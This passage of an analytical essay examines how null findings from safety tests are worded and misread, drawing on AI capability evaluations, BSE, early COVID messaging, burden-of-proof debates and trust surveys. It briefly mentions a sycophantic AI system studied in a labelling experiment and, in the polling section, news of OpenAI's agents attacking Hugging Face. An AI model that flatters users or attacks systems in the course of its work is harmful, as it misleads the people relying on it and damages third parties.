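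Brent and McKelvey also warn that flawed safety assessments can create a false sense of security. They challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

The novice trial by Hong and colleagues bears on that argument because it tested people at the bench instead of grading their plans. The paper's title, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives the date of the models and the type of user. Active Site, which ran the trial, titled its own summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* That title is easier to read, but "frontier", like "current", soon refers to newer models, so the model version had become vaguer before any journalist was involved.

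Accurate headlines about the trial could also seem to contradict other accurate headlines about the same models. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which don't measure hands-on skill. "AI beats virologists" and "AI gives novices no clear advantage in the lab" might therefore both be fair headlines in the same month. A reader who sees only one will get a badly incomplete picture.

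### "Cannot rule out" as news

In August 2026 OpenAI made the opposite kind of statement when it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High in its safety framework. Reuters used the headline "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra", and Help Net Security, a specialist site, used "OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities".

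Both headlines treat the phrase as a warning, which is unsurprising because the phrase probably does suggest danger. "Flags" suggests that OpenAI had seen something worth pointing out, which the phrase alone doesn't establish. But both headlines named the model and kept the uncertainty by using "possible" and "potential". Several of the 2024 headlines did worse on these points, perhaps because doubt about a danger is news, while doubt about a reassuring result makes the story less clear.

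On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical-level model, so readers who had taken the August statement as a warning were right. This one case doesn't show that "cannot rule out" usually means "probably yes". Google DeepMind used the phrase about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think before deciding that the model was below the threshold. Axios reported the September announcement under the headline "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools", which mentions the company's precaution but not that the doubt in the August statement had been resolved.

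### Where the changes enter

The table compares the original claims with the headlines and shows what readers could learn from the headline or article about the model, the sample and the uncertainty. The last two rows cover headlines only.

| Original claim | Outlet and headline | Model version | Sample | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift"; not conclusive | Bloomberg: "OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons" | GPT-4; wrong about who had the unrestricted version | Yes | In the article |
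| Same | The Verge: "OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons" | "ChatGPT" in the headline, GPT-4 in the article; same mistake | Yes | In the article, with the footnote |
| Same | Business Insider: "ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says" | "ChatGPT" in the headline, GPT-4 in the article; same mistake | Yes | In the article |
| Same | The Independent: "…but says it probably won't happen" | No | No | In the article |
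| Same | Semafor: "GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says" | GPT-4 | No | Only as "at most" |
| Same | DeepLearning.AI: "GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low" | GPT-4, both versions correct | Yes | Reported, then ignored |
| No significant difference in the viability of plans | DailyAI: "RAND report says LLMs don't increase risk of biological attacks" | "Current LLMs" in the article | No | Partly, in the article |
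| "Cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | Reuters: "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra" | Astra | None to report | In the headline |
| Same | Help Net Security: "OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities" | Astra | None to report | In the headline |

Journalists are only partly to blame for this. RAND's newsletter was worded at least as strongly as DailyAI's headline. OpenAI published its study as a web page without a separate press release, so the summary at the top served as one, and most of the news articles repeated or paraphrased its "at most". But the switch from an amount of help to a probability seems to have happened in newsrooms.

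Research on health news has found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Forty percent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further in applying animal research to people.

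The news stories tended to match the releases. When a release contained an exaggerated causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The figures were 58% and 17% for advice, and 86% and 10% for claims about people based on animal research. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, so press offices may not lose much coverage by avoiding exaggeration.

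This study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Everyone who writes about certain findings may be tempted to exaggerate them. The study also looked at claims that something has an effect, whereas the likely exaggeration of a null result is to conclude that there is no effect because none was found. The RAND case fits the pattern, but a single case can only illustrate it.

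It is less clear how journalists judge null results in particular. The closest evidence comes from *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* (Bottesini, Aschwanden and colleagues, 2023), although its experiment did not compare null findings with positive ones. In the experiment, 181 science journalists rated short descriptions of invented psychology findings. Larger samples made them rate a finding as more trustworthy and newsworthy. The prestige of the researchers' university had no effect, and the results for p-values were inconclusive.

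The 2024 coverage suggests that journalists notice sample size but may not know how to interpret it when a study has a null result. Bloomberg, The Verge, Business Insider, Gizmodo and DeepLearning.AI all reported that OpenAI had recruited 50 experts and 50 students. None explained that this left 25 people in each group, or that OpenAI had warned that the study could detect only very large effects. Readers who saw that the study had 100 participants, half of them with doctorates in biology, might reasonably have found it more reassuring as a result.

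## How officials and legislators use null findings

Officials and legislators often work from the same kind of summary as newspaper readers, but they also have to decide what to do and explain the decision to the public. In the best documented example, British officials and politicians told the public for nearly ten years that there was no evidence that BSE could pass from cattle to humans, before the government announced in March 1996 that it probably had.

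### British beef, 1986 to 1996

BSE emerged in British cattle in November 1986. Cummings accepts that "There is no evidence that BSE is transmissible to humans" was true then and for several years afterwards. But nobody could have had much evidence yet, because related diseases can take decades to cause symptoms. Suppose the shortest incubation period in people was ten years. Anyone infected in November 1986 would have had no symptoms until at least November 1996, so a search for patients in the early 1990s would have found none whether or not BSE could infect people. That negative result would have had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would have been no reason for reassurance.

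Officials did have a better argument, which came from sheep. The long French study of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease had given researchers good reason to conclude that scrapie does not infect humans, and according to Cummings this conclusion became the basis of later risk assessments for BSE. The search had been thorough, but it was a search for a different disease. It could reassure people about beef only if BSE behaved like scrapie, and no amount of research on scrapie alone could establish that. (Someone who relies on the 2025 laboratory trial to judge a 2026 model makes a similar assumption.)

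In May 1990, a domestic cat was found to have a disease of the same family, which gave people reason to doubt the comparison because BSE had possibly crossed into another species. The Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, the government's scientific advisers on these diseases, held an emergency meeting and wrote to the Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson. They judged any risk from eating beef to be "minute" and added that there was "no scientific justification for not eating British beef". The committee thus treated eating beef as the default and expected a scientific reason for stopping, while a worried parent might instead have wanted a scientific reason to continue.

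Kenneth Calman, who was Chief Medical Officer by January 1994, began his "no evidence whatever" statement with "On the basis of the work done so far". That qualification was accurate, but he didn't explain how little that work could have revealed. He came much closer to explaining this in October 1995, in a more careful statement that mentioned the long incubation period. The announcement that BSE had probably infected people came five months later, on 20 March 1996.

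Officials kept using the wording despite this experience. After the announcement, the advisory committee told the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, that there was "no reason to believe that children are particularly susceptible to BSE". Scientists had only just identified the first human cases, so it seems unlikely that anyone had much evidence about children either way.

### What the Phillips inquiry concluded

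The BSE Inquiry, chaired by Lord Phillips, examined the emergence of the disease and the government's response up to the day of the announcement. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) accepts that the government did not conceal the growing evidence against the idea that BSE would behave like scrapie. But officials did not tell the public that this evidence had changed how likely they thought it was that BSE could infect people. Someone could therefore have heard about the cat without knowing that anyone in government was more worried than before.

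The inquiry also criticised officials for sometimes calling beef safe without explaining that this depended on precautions. The government had introduced these precautions to protect people in case BSE was transmissible, and the experts who considered beef safe assumed that people would follow them properly. By leaving this out, the inquiry found, officials conveyed "not merely that beef was safe but that BSE was not transmissible". It judged that this impression was a significant factor in the public's feeling of betrayal in March 1996.

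The government acted as though BSE might infect people but often spoke as though it couldn't. It may have had decent motives, such as avoiding panic, and the precautions were sensible. But people who don't know that a safety claim depends on precautions have no reason to care whether anyone is following them.

These findings help show whether the "no evidence" sentence or the plain assurance that beef was safe misled people, which Cummings's evidence left open. The inquiry attributes the misunderstanding to the assurance, from which people inferred that the disease itself could not harm them. The "no evidence" sentence may also have misled people, though. Officials used both together, and an inquiry that works from documents and witnesses can't separate their effects as an experiment could.

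The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. An official who announced that Fable 5 was safe to release, without mentioning the filters that block high-risk work, would give the impression that the underlying model has no dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic's card contradicts. If someone later found a way around the filters, people might reasonably feel that the official had misled them, even if the announcement was defensible.

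### Eleven days in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) reversed its message much faster when a new coronavirus appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a notice dated 12 January, reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" and no infections among healthcare workers. The second finding was useful because people who treat patients are often among the first to fall ill when a disease spreads from person to person. WHO was vouching for a search that others had carried out, since it had received its details from China's National Health Commission and wrote that it was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations".

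Two days later WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had "found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". But according to WHO's timeline of the pandemic, its technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, told reporters the same day that there may have been limited transmission among the 41 confirmed cases, mainly within families. She added that this would not be surprising, given experience with SARS, MERS and other respiratory viruses.

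Both messages could be accurate, but the briefing was much more useful to someone deciding what to do because it gave a reason to think transmission likely before seeing any evidence from Wuhan. As a hypothetical example, a reader might think transmission is 80% likely because similar viruses spread between people. If the early investigation had only a 30% chance of detecting such spread, and no chance of a false alarm, a negative result should lower the reader's estimate to about 74%. The tweet alone gave readers neither a reason to expect transmission nor any estimate of how likely the investigation was to miss it.

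Business Insider repeated a report that discomfort inside WHO with Van Kerkhove's warnings had prompted the tweet, though this account is second-hand and deserves some caution. The outlet also reported that Chinese officials were withholding information at the time and took another six days to publish it. If so, WHO passed a null result to the public without access to everything its source knew. A minister who repeats an AI company's negative test result is in much the same position, unless the government has run its own tests.

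WHO experts visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, and on 22 January the mission reported evidence of transmission between people. The next day, 11 days after the finding of "no clear evidence", WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) said, "Human-to-human transmission is occurring". The committee had seen a preliminary estimate that each infected person was infecting between 1.4 and 2.5 others.

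Later accounts also changed what WHO had said. Fox News' *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission of coronavirus* turns "no clear evidence" into "no human transmission" in its headline and opening lines, then quotes the tweet correctly. Readers who complain that WHO denied transmission may therefore be remembering a journalist's inference from the absence of evidence. That only partly excuses WHO, which could have predicted how people would read the tweet.

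An independent panel that reviewed the response thought even the more cautious message had been too weak. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the panel criticised WHO for warning only of a "possibility" of transmission when it could have told countries earlier that the virus could spread between people. The panel also thought the outbreak probably qualified as an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. Several members of the emergency committee had thought it was too early to declare one, partly because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of a declaration. Officials often have to make a yes-or-no decision when the evidence supports only a probability, such as 12% or 60%.

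### How conditions drop out of official statements

In less dramatic cases, officials have made different claims about what looks like the same finding. Cummings collected several examples about PIP, a brand of silicone breast implant. In January 2012 Bruce Keogh, medical director of Britain's National Health Service, presented an expert group's interim report. The group wrote that, on the available data, there was no evidence that PIP implants carried a higher risk of breast cancer "than other silicone gel implants". In May, Ireland's Chief Medical Officer released advice that there was "no evidence of increased risk of cancer for women with this implant".

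The Irish version covers all cancers, whereas the British one covers breast cancer, and the Irish version gives no comparison. A woman might take it to mean that her risk is no higher than it would be without an implant, which the British group had not claimed. The Irish authorities may have had further evidence for their wording, since they issued their advice four months later, but a reader can't tell from the sentence. Similarly, Google DeepMind's result for Gemini 3 Pro, "No significant uplift versus prior models", becomes a much broader claim if an official leaves out the last three words.

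Careful scholars can also drop qualifiers from a null finding. In May 1999 Liam Donaldson, then the UK's Chief Medical Officer, and Robert May concluded that there was "no current evidence" to suggest that "the process of genetic modification is inherently harmful". This narrow statement about a technique leaves open the possibility that a particular modified crop is harmful. When Cummings uses it as a premise, she paraphrases it as there being no evidence that genetic modification of food is harmful, dropping "current", "process" and "inherently". Her article is about how such statements work, so it would be unfair to expect a busy legislator to do better without help.

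### How policymakers respond to research results

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Vivalt and Coville worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test how policymakers weigh studies. They asked policymakers, development practitioners and researchers what effects they expected development programs to have, and then showed them results from evaluations of such programs. Before seeing any results, the policymakers expected larger benefits than the other groups and were more certain about them, although they reported knowing less about the programs.

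Participants in these experiments changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt uses the title phrase to mean the second habit, not taking enough account of how uncertain an estimate is. This matters a great deal for null results, because two studies that both estimate an effect of zero can deserve very different responses depending on how uncertain those estimates are.

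For example, suppose an official expects access to an AI model to raise novices' success at some dangerous task by 10 percentage points. A study then estimates that the increase is zero. If the official's uncertainty and the study's error both follow a bell curve, the best new estimate is an average that weights each number by 1 divided by the square of its margin of error:

new estimate = (10 / a² + 0 / b²) / (1 / a² + 1 / b²)

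Here *a* is the official's margin of error and *b* is the study's, both at 95%.

| Official's expectation beforehand | After a precise study (0, give or take 4 points) | After an imprecise study (0, give or take 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, give or take 10 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 10 points, give or take 4 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

An official who was initially unsure should almost abandon the idea of a large effect after the precise study, but should lower their estimate only slightly after the imprecise one. Someone who ignores the margin of error would respond to both studies in the same way. The second row shows that an official who is very sure of the original figure should still expect half of it after a precise null result. Officials who are more certain than their knowledge justifies will therefore learn too little from good studies.

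The preference for good news may have the opposite effect in AI safety. Policymakers who discount bad news will give too little weight to an evaluation that finds a development program had no effect, since that is usually bad news. The same habit would lead them to give too much weight to a dangerous-capability evaluation that finds nothing, which is good news for almost everyone. This is only a prediction, because nobody in these experiments judged an AI test.

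There are also reasons to doubt that the good-news effect would carry over. *Belief updating*, a laboratory experiment on financial beliefs, found no evidence of it, although the strength of this null result also depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Its participants came close to Bayes' rule on average, though individuals differed substantially. According to the paper, earlier evidence for the effect concerned beliefs that matter to people's view of themselves. An official who has spent years persuading AI companies to invest might well feel that a model's safety reflects on them, while a legislator who has just joined the relevant committee might not.

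### Who has to prove what

AI has had no equivalent of the BSE Inquiry, so there is much less evidence of how governments handle negative test results. At least one government body has been careful. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, stated in 2024 that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that provides confident assurance that a system is safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) quote this in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals for AI treaties. They support it by noting that changes to the prompts can alter a model's score considerably and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm.

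If a clean result can't certify that a model is safe, policymakers need a rule for what to do in the meantime. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Luca Righetti, later a senior author on the Active Site trial, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can justify something as drastic as a pause in development. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The review presents Righetti's position as a practical judgment about what will persuade people, not necessarily a view of how things ought to be.

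Righetti also argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He proposes starting from a result that would convince policymakers and the public, then working backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomized trial of whether non-experts could create biological weapons.

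Active Site's 2025 trial was about as close to that example as anyone could safely get, and its results were inconclusive. At a hearing on a bill to restrict models like the ones it tested, a legislator who opposes the bill could say that novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it, so there is no demonstrated danger to restrict. A supporter could say that the results are compatible with AI more than doubling novices' success, so nobody has demonstrated safety. Both would be describing the trial accurately, but they disagree about which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

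Part of this disagreement is about costs, and a simple formula helps to separate that part out. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous after testing, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit that society gives up by holding back a harmless one. Releasing the model is the better choice when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

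The hypothetical model from earlier had a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. A negative result reduced this to 2.6% if the test's sensitivity was 90%, 11.6% if it was 50%, and 17.4% if it was 20%. If a dangerous release would be nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the highest acceptable probability of danger is 10%, and only a negative result from the most sensitive test would justify release. If it would be three times as bad, the limit is 25%, and an official could release the model without testing it. If it would be 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%, and none of the tests could justify release. People who disagree about how bad each mistake would be can therefore agree about everything in a system card and still reach opposite decisions.

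The formula leaves out choices in between, such as releasing a model with safeguards, which several developers have done when they could not rule out a danger. It also treats the quality of the test as fixed, though the rule may affect how well companies test.

That effect on testing is perhaps the strongest reason to ask developers to show that their models are safe. Developers choose the tests, the budget and much of what outsiders get to see. If regulators can act only on evidence of danger, a developer that wants to avoid restrictions is better off with a weak test. A test with a sensitivity of 20% would flag only 40 of the 200 dangerous models in the earlier example, compared with 180 for a test with a sensitivity of 90%. Requiring evidence of safety gives developers a reason to pay for a better test, because a weak one wouldn't provide that evidence. Waiting for evidence of danger also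 delays precautions. With BSE, anyone who waited for evidence of harm to humans would have waited until people were dying.

Opponents can reply that nobody can prove safety in general. There will always be another prompt, tool or group of users that the testers did not try, so a regulator determined to say no will always have an excuse. Restrictions also harm people who are harder to identify, such as patients who would have benefited from research a model could have sped up.

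A regulator could apply the stricter rule without demanding certainty by requiring a test that would have, say, a 90% chance of detecting a specified danger if it were present. This is probably more workable than either extreme, though someone would still have to estimate the test's sensitivity.

Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review avoid the dispute for smaller models by setting a threshold for the computation used in training. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ operations, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have started at 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times Miotti and Wasil's figure. Developers below the threshold don't have to show that their models are safe, while those above it face requirements even if nobody has found a danger. Training computation is only a rough guide to risk, and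 any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods become more efficient.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of this kind. It would require audits of large models and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would still need a rule for audits that found no danger but could easily have missed it.

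## How users weigh a company's statement about its own product

People who read a company's safety claims have to judge the company as well as the test, since the same company usually built the model, chose the tests and wrote the report. Even an excellent test shouldn't reassure someone who thinks the company would have published the same claim whatever it found. Most readers probably discount the claims somewhat for this reason, but it is hard to know how much they should.

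### Adding the source to the calculation

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, extend the Bayesian account of evidence to include the person or organization reporting it. The reader works out how probable the report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, then averages the two according to how reliable the source seems:

P(report if danger) = P(report if danger and source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report if danger and source unreliable) × P(unreliable)

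The reader estimates how likely the company would be to report "no evidence of danger" if the danger existed, and how likely if it didn't, then divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Any doubt about the source brings that ratio closer to 1, so the report should change the reader's mind less.

Take the earlier hypothetical model, which had a 20% chance of being dangerous before a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. After a negative result, a reader who fully trusts the company would put the chance of danger at 2.6%. Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the company would write "we found no evidence" even if the test had detected something. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous. The test misses 20 of them and detects 180, but companies hide 54 of those detections, so 74 dangerous models get a clean report. So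 do 772 harmless models, of which 760 passed the test and 12 had false alarms that the companies hid. After a clean report, this reader should therefore put the chance of danger at 74 in 846, or 8.7%, more than three times the trusting reader's figure.

The arithmetic is the same if the reader suspects that the company never ran the test, because it could still truthfully write that it had found no evidence of danger. The table combines both suspicions into one number, the chance that the company would have published a clean report whether or not the product was dangerous. The other columns give the chance that the product is dangerous despite a clean report. The first two tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the perfect test never makes a mistake.

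| Chance of a clean report whatever the truth | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 90% | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 16.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A better test helps the company much less with suspicious readers than with trusting ones. Raising the sensitivity from 50% to 90% lowers a trusting reader's estimate by nine percentage points, but lowers the estimate of someone in the 50% row by less than four. Hahn and colleagues describe this as a levelling off, in which evidence from a partly reliable source can change people's beliefs only so far, however strong the evidence is.

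The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that companies hide dangers but don't invent them. Hahn and colleagues instead illustrate unreliability with a source that makes random mistakes in both directions. If a company misleads only by hiding dangers, its admissions of danger are evidence as strong as a fully reliable company's. A published positive result should raise the estimate from 20% to about 82% even for a reader in the 50% row, because a company that hides dangers would not have published it. Readers who distrust Anthropic therefore have good reason to believe its statement that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. They would have less reason if they thought the company was exaggerating the danger to make its product look powerful.

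### Whether people allow for the source

Hahn and colleagues tested their account on 97 sixth-form students (roughly 16 to 18 years old) at three schools in South Wales. The students read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he has read that experiments found no side effects. Versions of the dialogue varied the number of experiments (one or 50) and where Dave read about them (the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "wowee.com").

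Both the source and the number of experiments affected the students' ratings, and the source had the larger effect. The two also interacted as the Bayesian account predicts, with especially high ratings when 50 experiments appeared in *Science*. The students gave more weight to the extra experiments when they had a reason to believe the report.

But the sender of the circular email was an unreliable source with no obvious stake in the drug. A drug company describing its own drug would know far more than that sender and would also have a motive to mislead. We can't tell from the students' ratings how people weigh expertise against self-interest, which readers of a system card have to do.

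A second experiment used a product claim, though one based on positive evidence. In it, 120 Cardiff undergraduates reported how strongly they believed that a fictional energy drink would increase their energy, before and after they read an argument for it. The argument came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a junk email. An argument based on praise from athletes persuaded people more when it came from the watchdog. The source made no significant difference when the argument cited ingredients and repeated independent tests.

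The experiment doesn't establish that detailed evidence can make up for a doubtful source, which would let companies win over sceptical readers by describing their tests properly. It had only 20 people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a difference. The email also said that others had run the tests, which a company can't say about its internal evaluations.

### What surveys ask about trust

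Recent American surveys have found little trust in AI companies, although they measure different kinds of trust. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, is the most relevant to safety testing. It asked people whom they would trust more, if forced to choose, to judge whether "the model" was safe. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose "the AI company, Anthropic", and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

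Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that the survey ran during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. The 38% to 9% split among Republicans may reflect some people taking sides in that dispute. The question also didn't offer independent testers as an option, and most people declined to choose, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks about company testing in general.

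Other surveys suggest that people would prefer independent testers to either. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a nationally representative Gallup survey about who should conduct safety tests before companies release AI systems. Independent experts had the support of 72%, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. (These add up to more than 100%, so many people must have wanted more than one kind of tester.)

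YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). The result is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Anthropic's own industry.

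The most recent polls had similar results. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 found that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Both polls followed news of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, so the results may partly reflect the industry's troubles that summer.

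Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. The survey was about businesses in general, most of which use AI models rather than build them.

None of this gives a figure for the left-hand column of the table. Someone can distrust a company's leaders, or not want them making decisions for society, and still doubt that they would publish a false test result. To measure that belief, researchers would have to ask people something like "If this company's tests had shown that its model could help build a weapon, how likely is it that the company would have told the public?"

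Government testers won't reassure everyone either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country compared. The global average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. The same finding from a country's own government institute might therefore persuade many more people in Singapore than in the United States.

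### Labels, certificates and warnings

Experiments on AI labels suggest that a short statement about a product can change what people think of it without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Participants saw either no label, a basic statement that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about its impact.

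The basic statement had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the system. The largest drop from either warning was 0.18 standard deviations, in trust in the system's morals. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw no label was more trusting than about 57% of those who saw that warning, where 50% would mean no difference. Trust in the system's performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations. The warnings had limited effect on how far the system's advice swayed people, and no significant effect on whether they felt it understood and cared about them.

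Flattering words can similarly affect some judgments but not others. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 online participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judged three scenarios involving AI in cars. The wording did not significantly affect those judgments, but people who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected the technology to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. A company that calls its model trustworthy may therefore make it seem well-meaning without persuading people that it will behave well in a particular case.

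The evidence on certificates is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment services, cites a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels and a 2016 study in which assurance seals on shopping websites raised users' trust. Labels can raise trust in a system that seems fairly untrustworthy but add nothing once it seems trustworthy enough, according to 2020 work the paper also cites, which might reconcile the two results. About 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said certification was very important to them when choosing a financial adviser, but what people call important in a survey may not change their behavior.

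Who issues the label probably matters as well. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people had mixed feelings about letting companies certify themselves. One wanted "something centralized" so that not just anyone could make up their own label. Another worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The interviews collected opinions about what would work and did not measure whether any label changed anyone's trust.

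### An experiment that seems to be missing

A single query in one archive of research papers returned no experiments that gave lay readers sentences from AI safety reports and measured what the readers concluded. Such a limited search could easily miss a relevant study, so one may well exist.

The closest study found is *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which tested a short document describing the risks and benefits of an AI use. It collected 235 responses, 105 from ordinary people and the rest from AI developers and compliance experts. Participants used the card to decide whether to recommend or reject an AI system. They liked its clear, concise layout, and one ordinary participant said it would save readers from consulting "more technical people". Some found it too simple for complex decisions.

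This is good evidence that people without technical training will read a risk document if it is short and well organized. But the study did not test statements that testers had looked for a danger and not found it. A card with "no evidence of weapons uplift" in large type could be easy to read and still leave people thinking that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. If the card also led them not to ask an expert, they might never discover the mistake.

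### Too much trust and too little

Readers can trust a company's clean report too much or too little. A trusting reader may assume that the company ran a strong test and would have reported any danger, and so put the chance of danger in the example at 2.6%. If the test had a sensitivity of only 50%, and there was a 30% chance that the company would have published a clean report even after finding danger, the right figure is 14.4%. A distrustful reader may ignore the report and stay at 20%, which is right only if the company was certain to publish it whether or not the product was dangerous.

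Fairly reasonable thinking can lead readers to dismiss a company's report. Hahn and colleagues note that a message can change how reliable its source seems. Suppose two readers both think there is a 30% chance that a company would publish a clean report regardless of what it found, but one thinks the model is 20% likely to be dangerous and the other thinks it is 80% likely. After a clean report based on the more sensitive test, the first reader should raise the chance that the company would have published one regardless to about 35%, and the second should raise it to about 61%. The second reader becomes more suspicious because they expected bad news. Yet this reader should still lower the chance of danger from 80% to about 61%, so it would be a mistake for them to give the report no weight because they think the company is probably hiding something.

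People who dismiss everything a company publishes also miss its warnings, which are much harder to explain by self-interest. Some readers still see self-interest in them. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

It isn't clear which mistake is more common. The polls suggest that distrust is widespread, but people may express distrust and still be reassured, much as the sycophancy warnings lowered trust without much changing the system's influence. About 6% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives, and they trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than other respondents did. They may be more likely to be too easily reassured, although they supported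 government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else (74% against 71%).

Researchers also can't conclude that someone dismissed a statement just because it barely changed their mind. In many older experiments, people watched an experimenter draw colored chips from a bag and estimated how likely it was to be one bag rather than another. They usually adjusted their estimates less than Bayes' rule recommends, so psychologists called them conservative. Hahn and colleagues point out that the draws were typically fixed in advance, so participants who didn't fully believe the experimenter may have been closer to the right answer than they seemed.

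The two mistakes call for different remedies. A trusting reader mostly needs to know how good the test was. A distrustful reader needs a reason to believe that the company would have reported a danger, so a more detailed description from the same company will help less. In the table, a reader in the 50% row who sees a clean report from a test with 90% sensitivity ends up with a 12.4% estimate of the chance of danger. If the company perfected its test, the estimate would fall only to 11.1%. If an outside tester ran the original test, and the reader thought there was only a 10% chance that this tester would publish a clean report regardless of the result, the estimate would fall to 4.7%.

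Independence can't make up for a poor test, though. An outside tester whose test had a sensitivity of 50% would leave the same reader at 12.6%, no better than the company's own report. An outsider with too little time or access could easily run a test that weak. Claims Journal reported that AI executives agreed with the White House in September 2026 to voluntary measures that include third-party safety assessments. How much those assessments should reassure anyone will depend on what the assessors can test and whether they can publish results the company dislikes.

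## Which wordings have been tested, and what they changed

Medical researchers have compared several ways of wording a negative test result. In a typical trial, each participant reads one randomly chosen version of the same information, and then everyone answers the same questions. Five of these studies are especially relevant to AI reports, though all of them are about cervical cancer or COVID-19. Three looked at how to describe residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a negative test. The other two looked at how to tell people that the evidence behind a claim is weak.

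### Telling people that some risk remains

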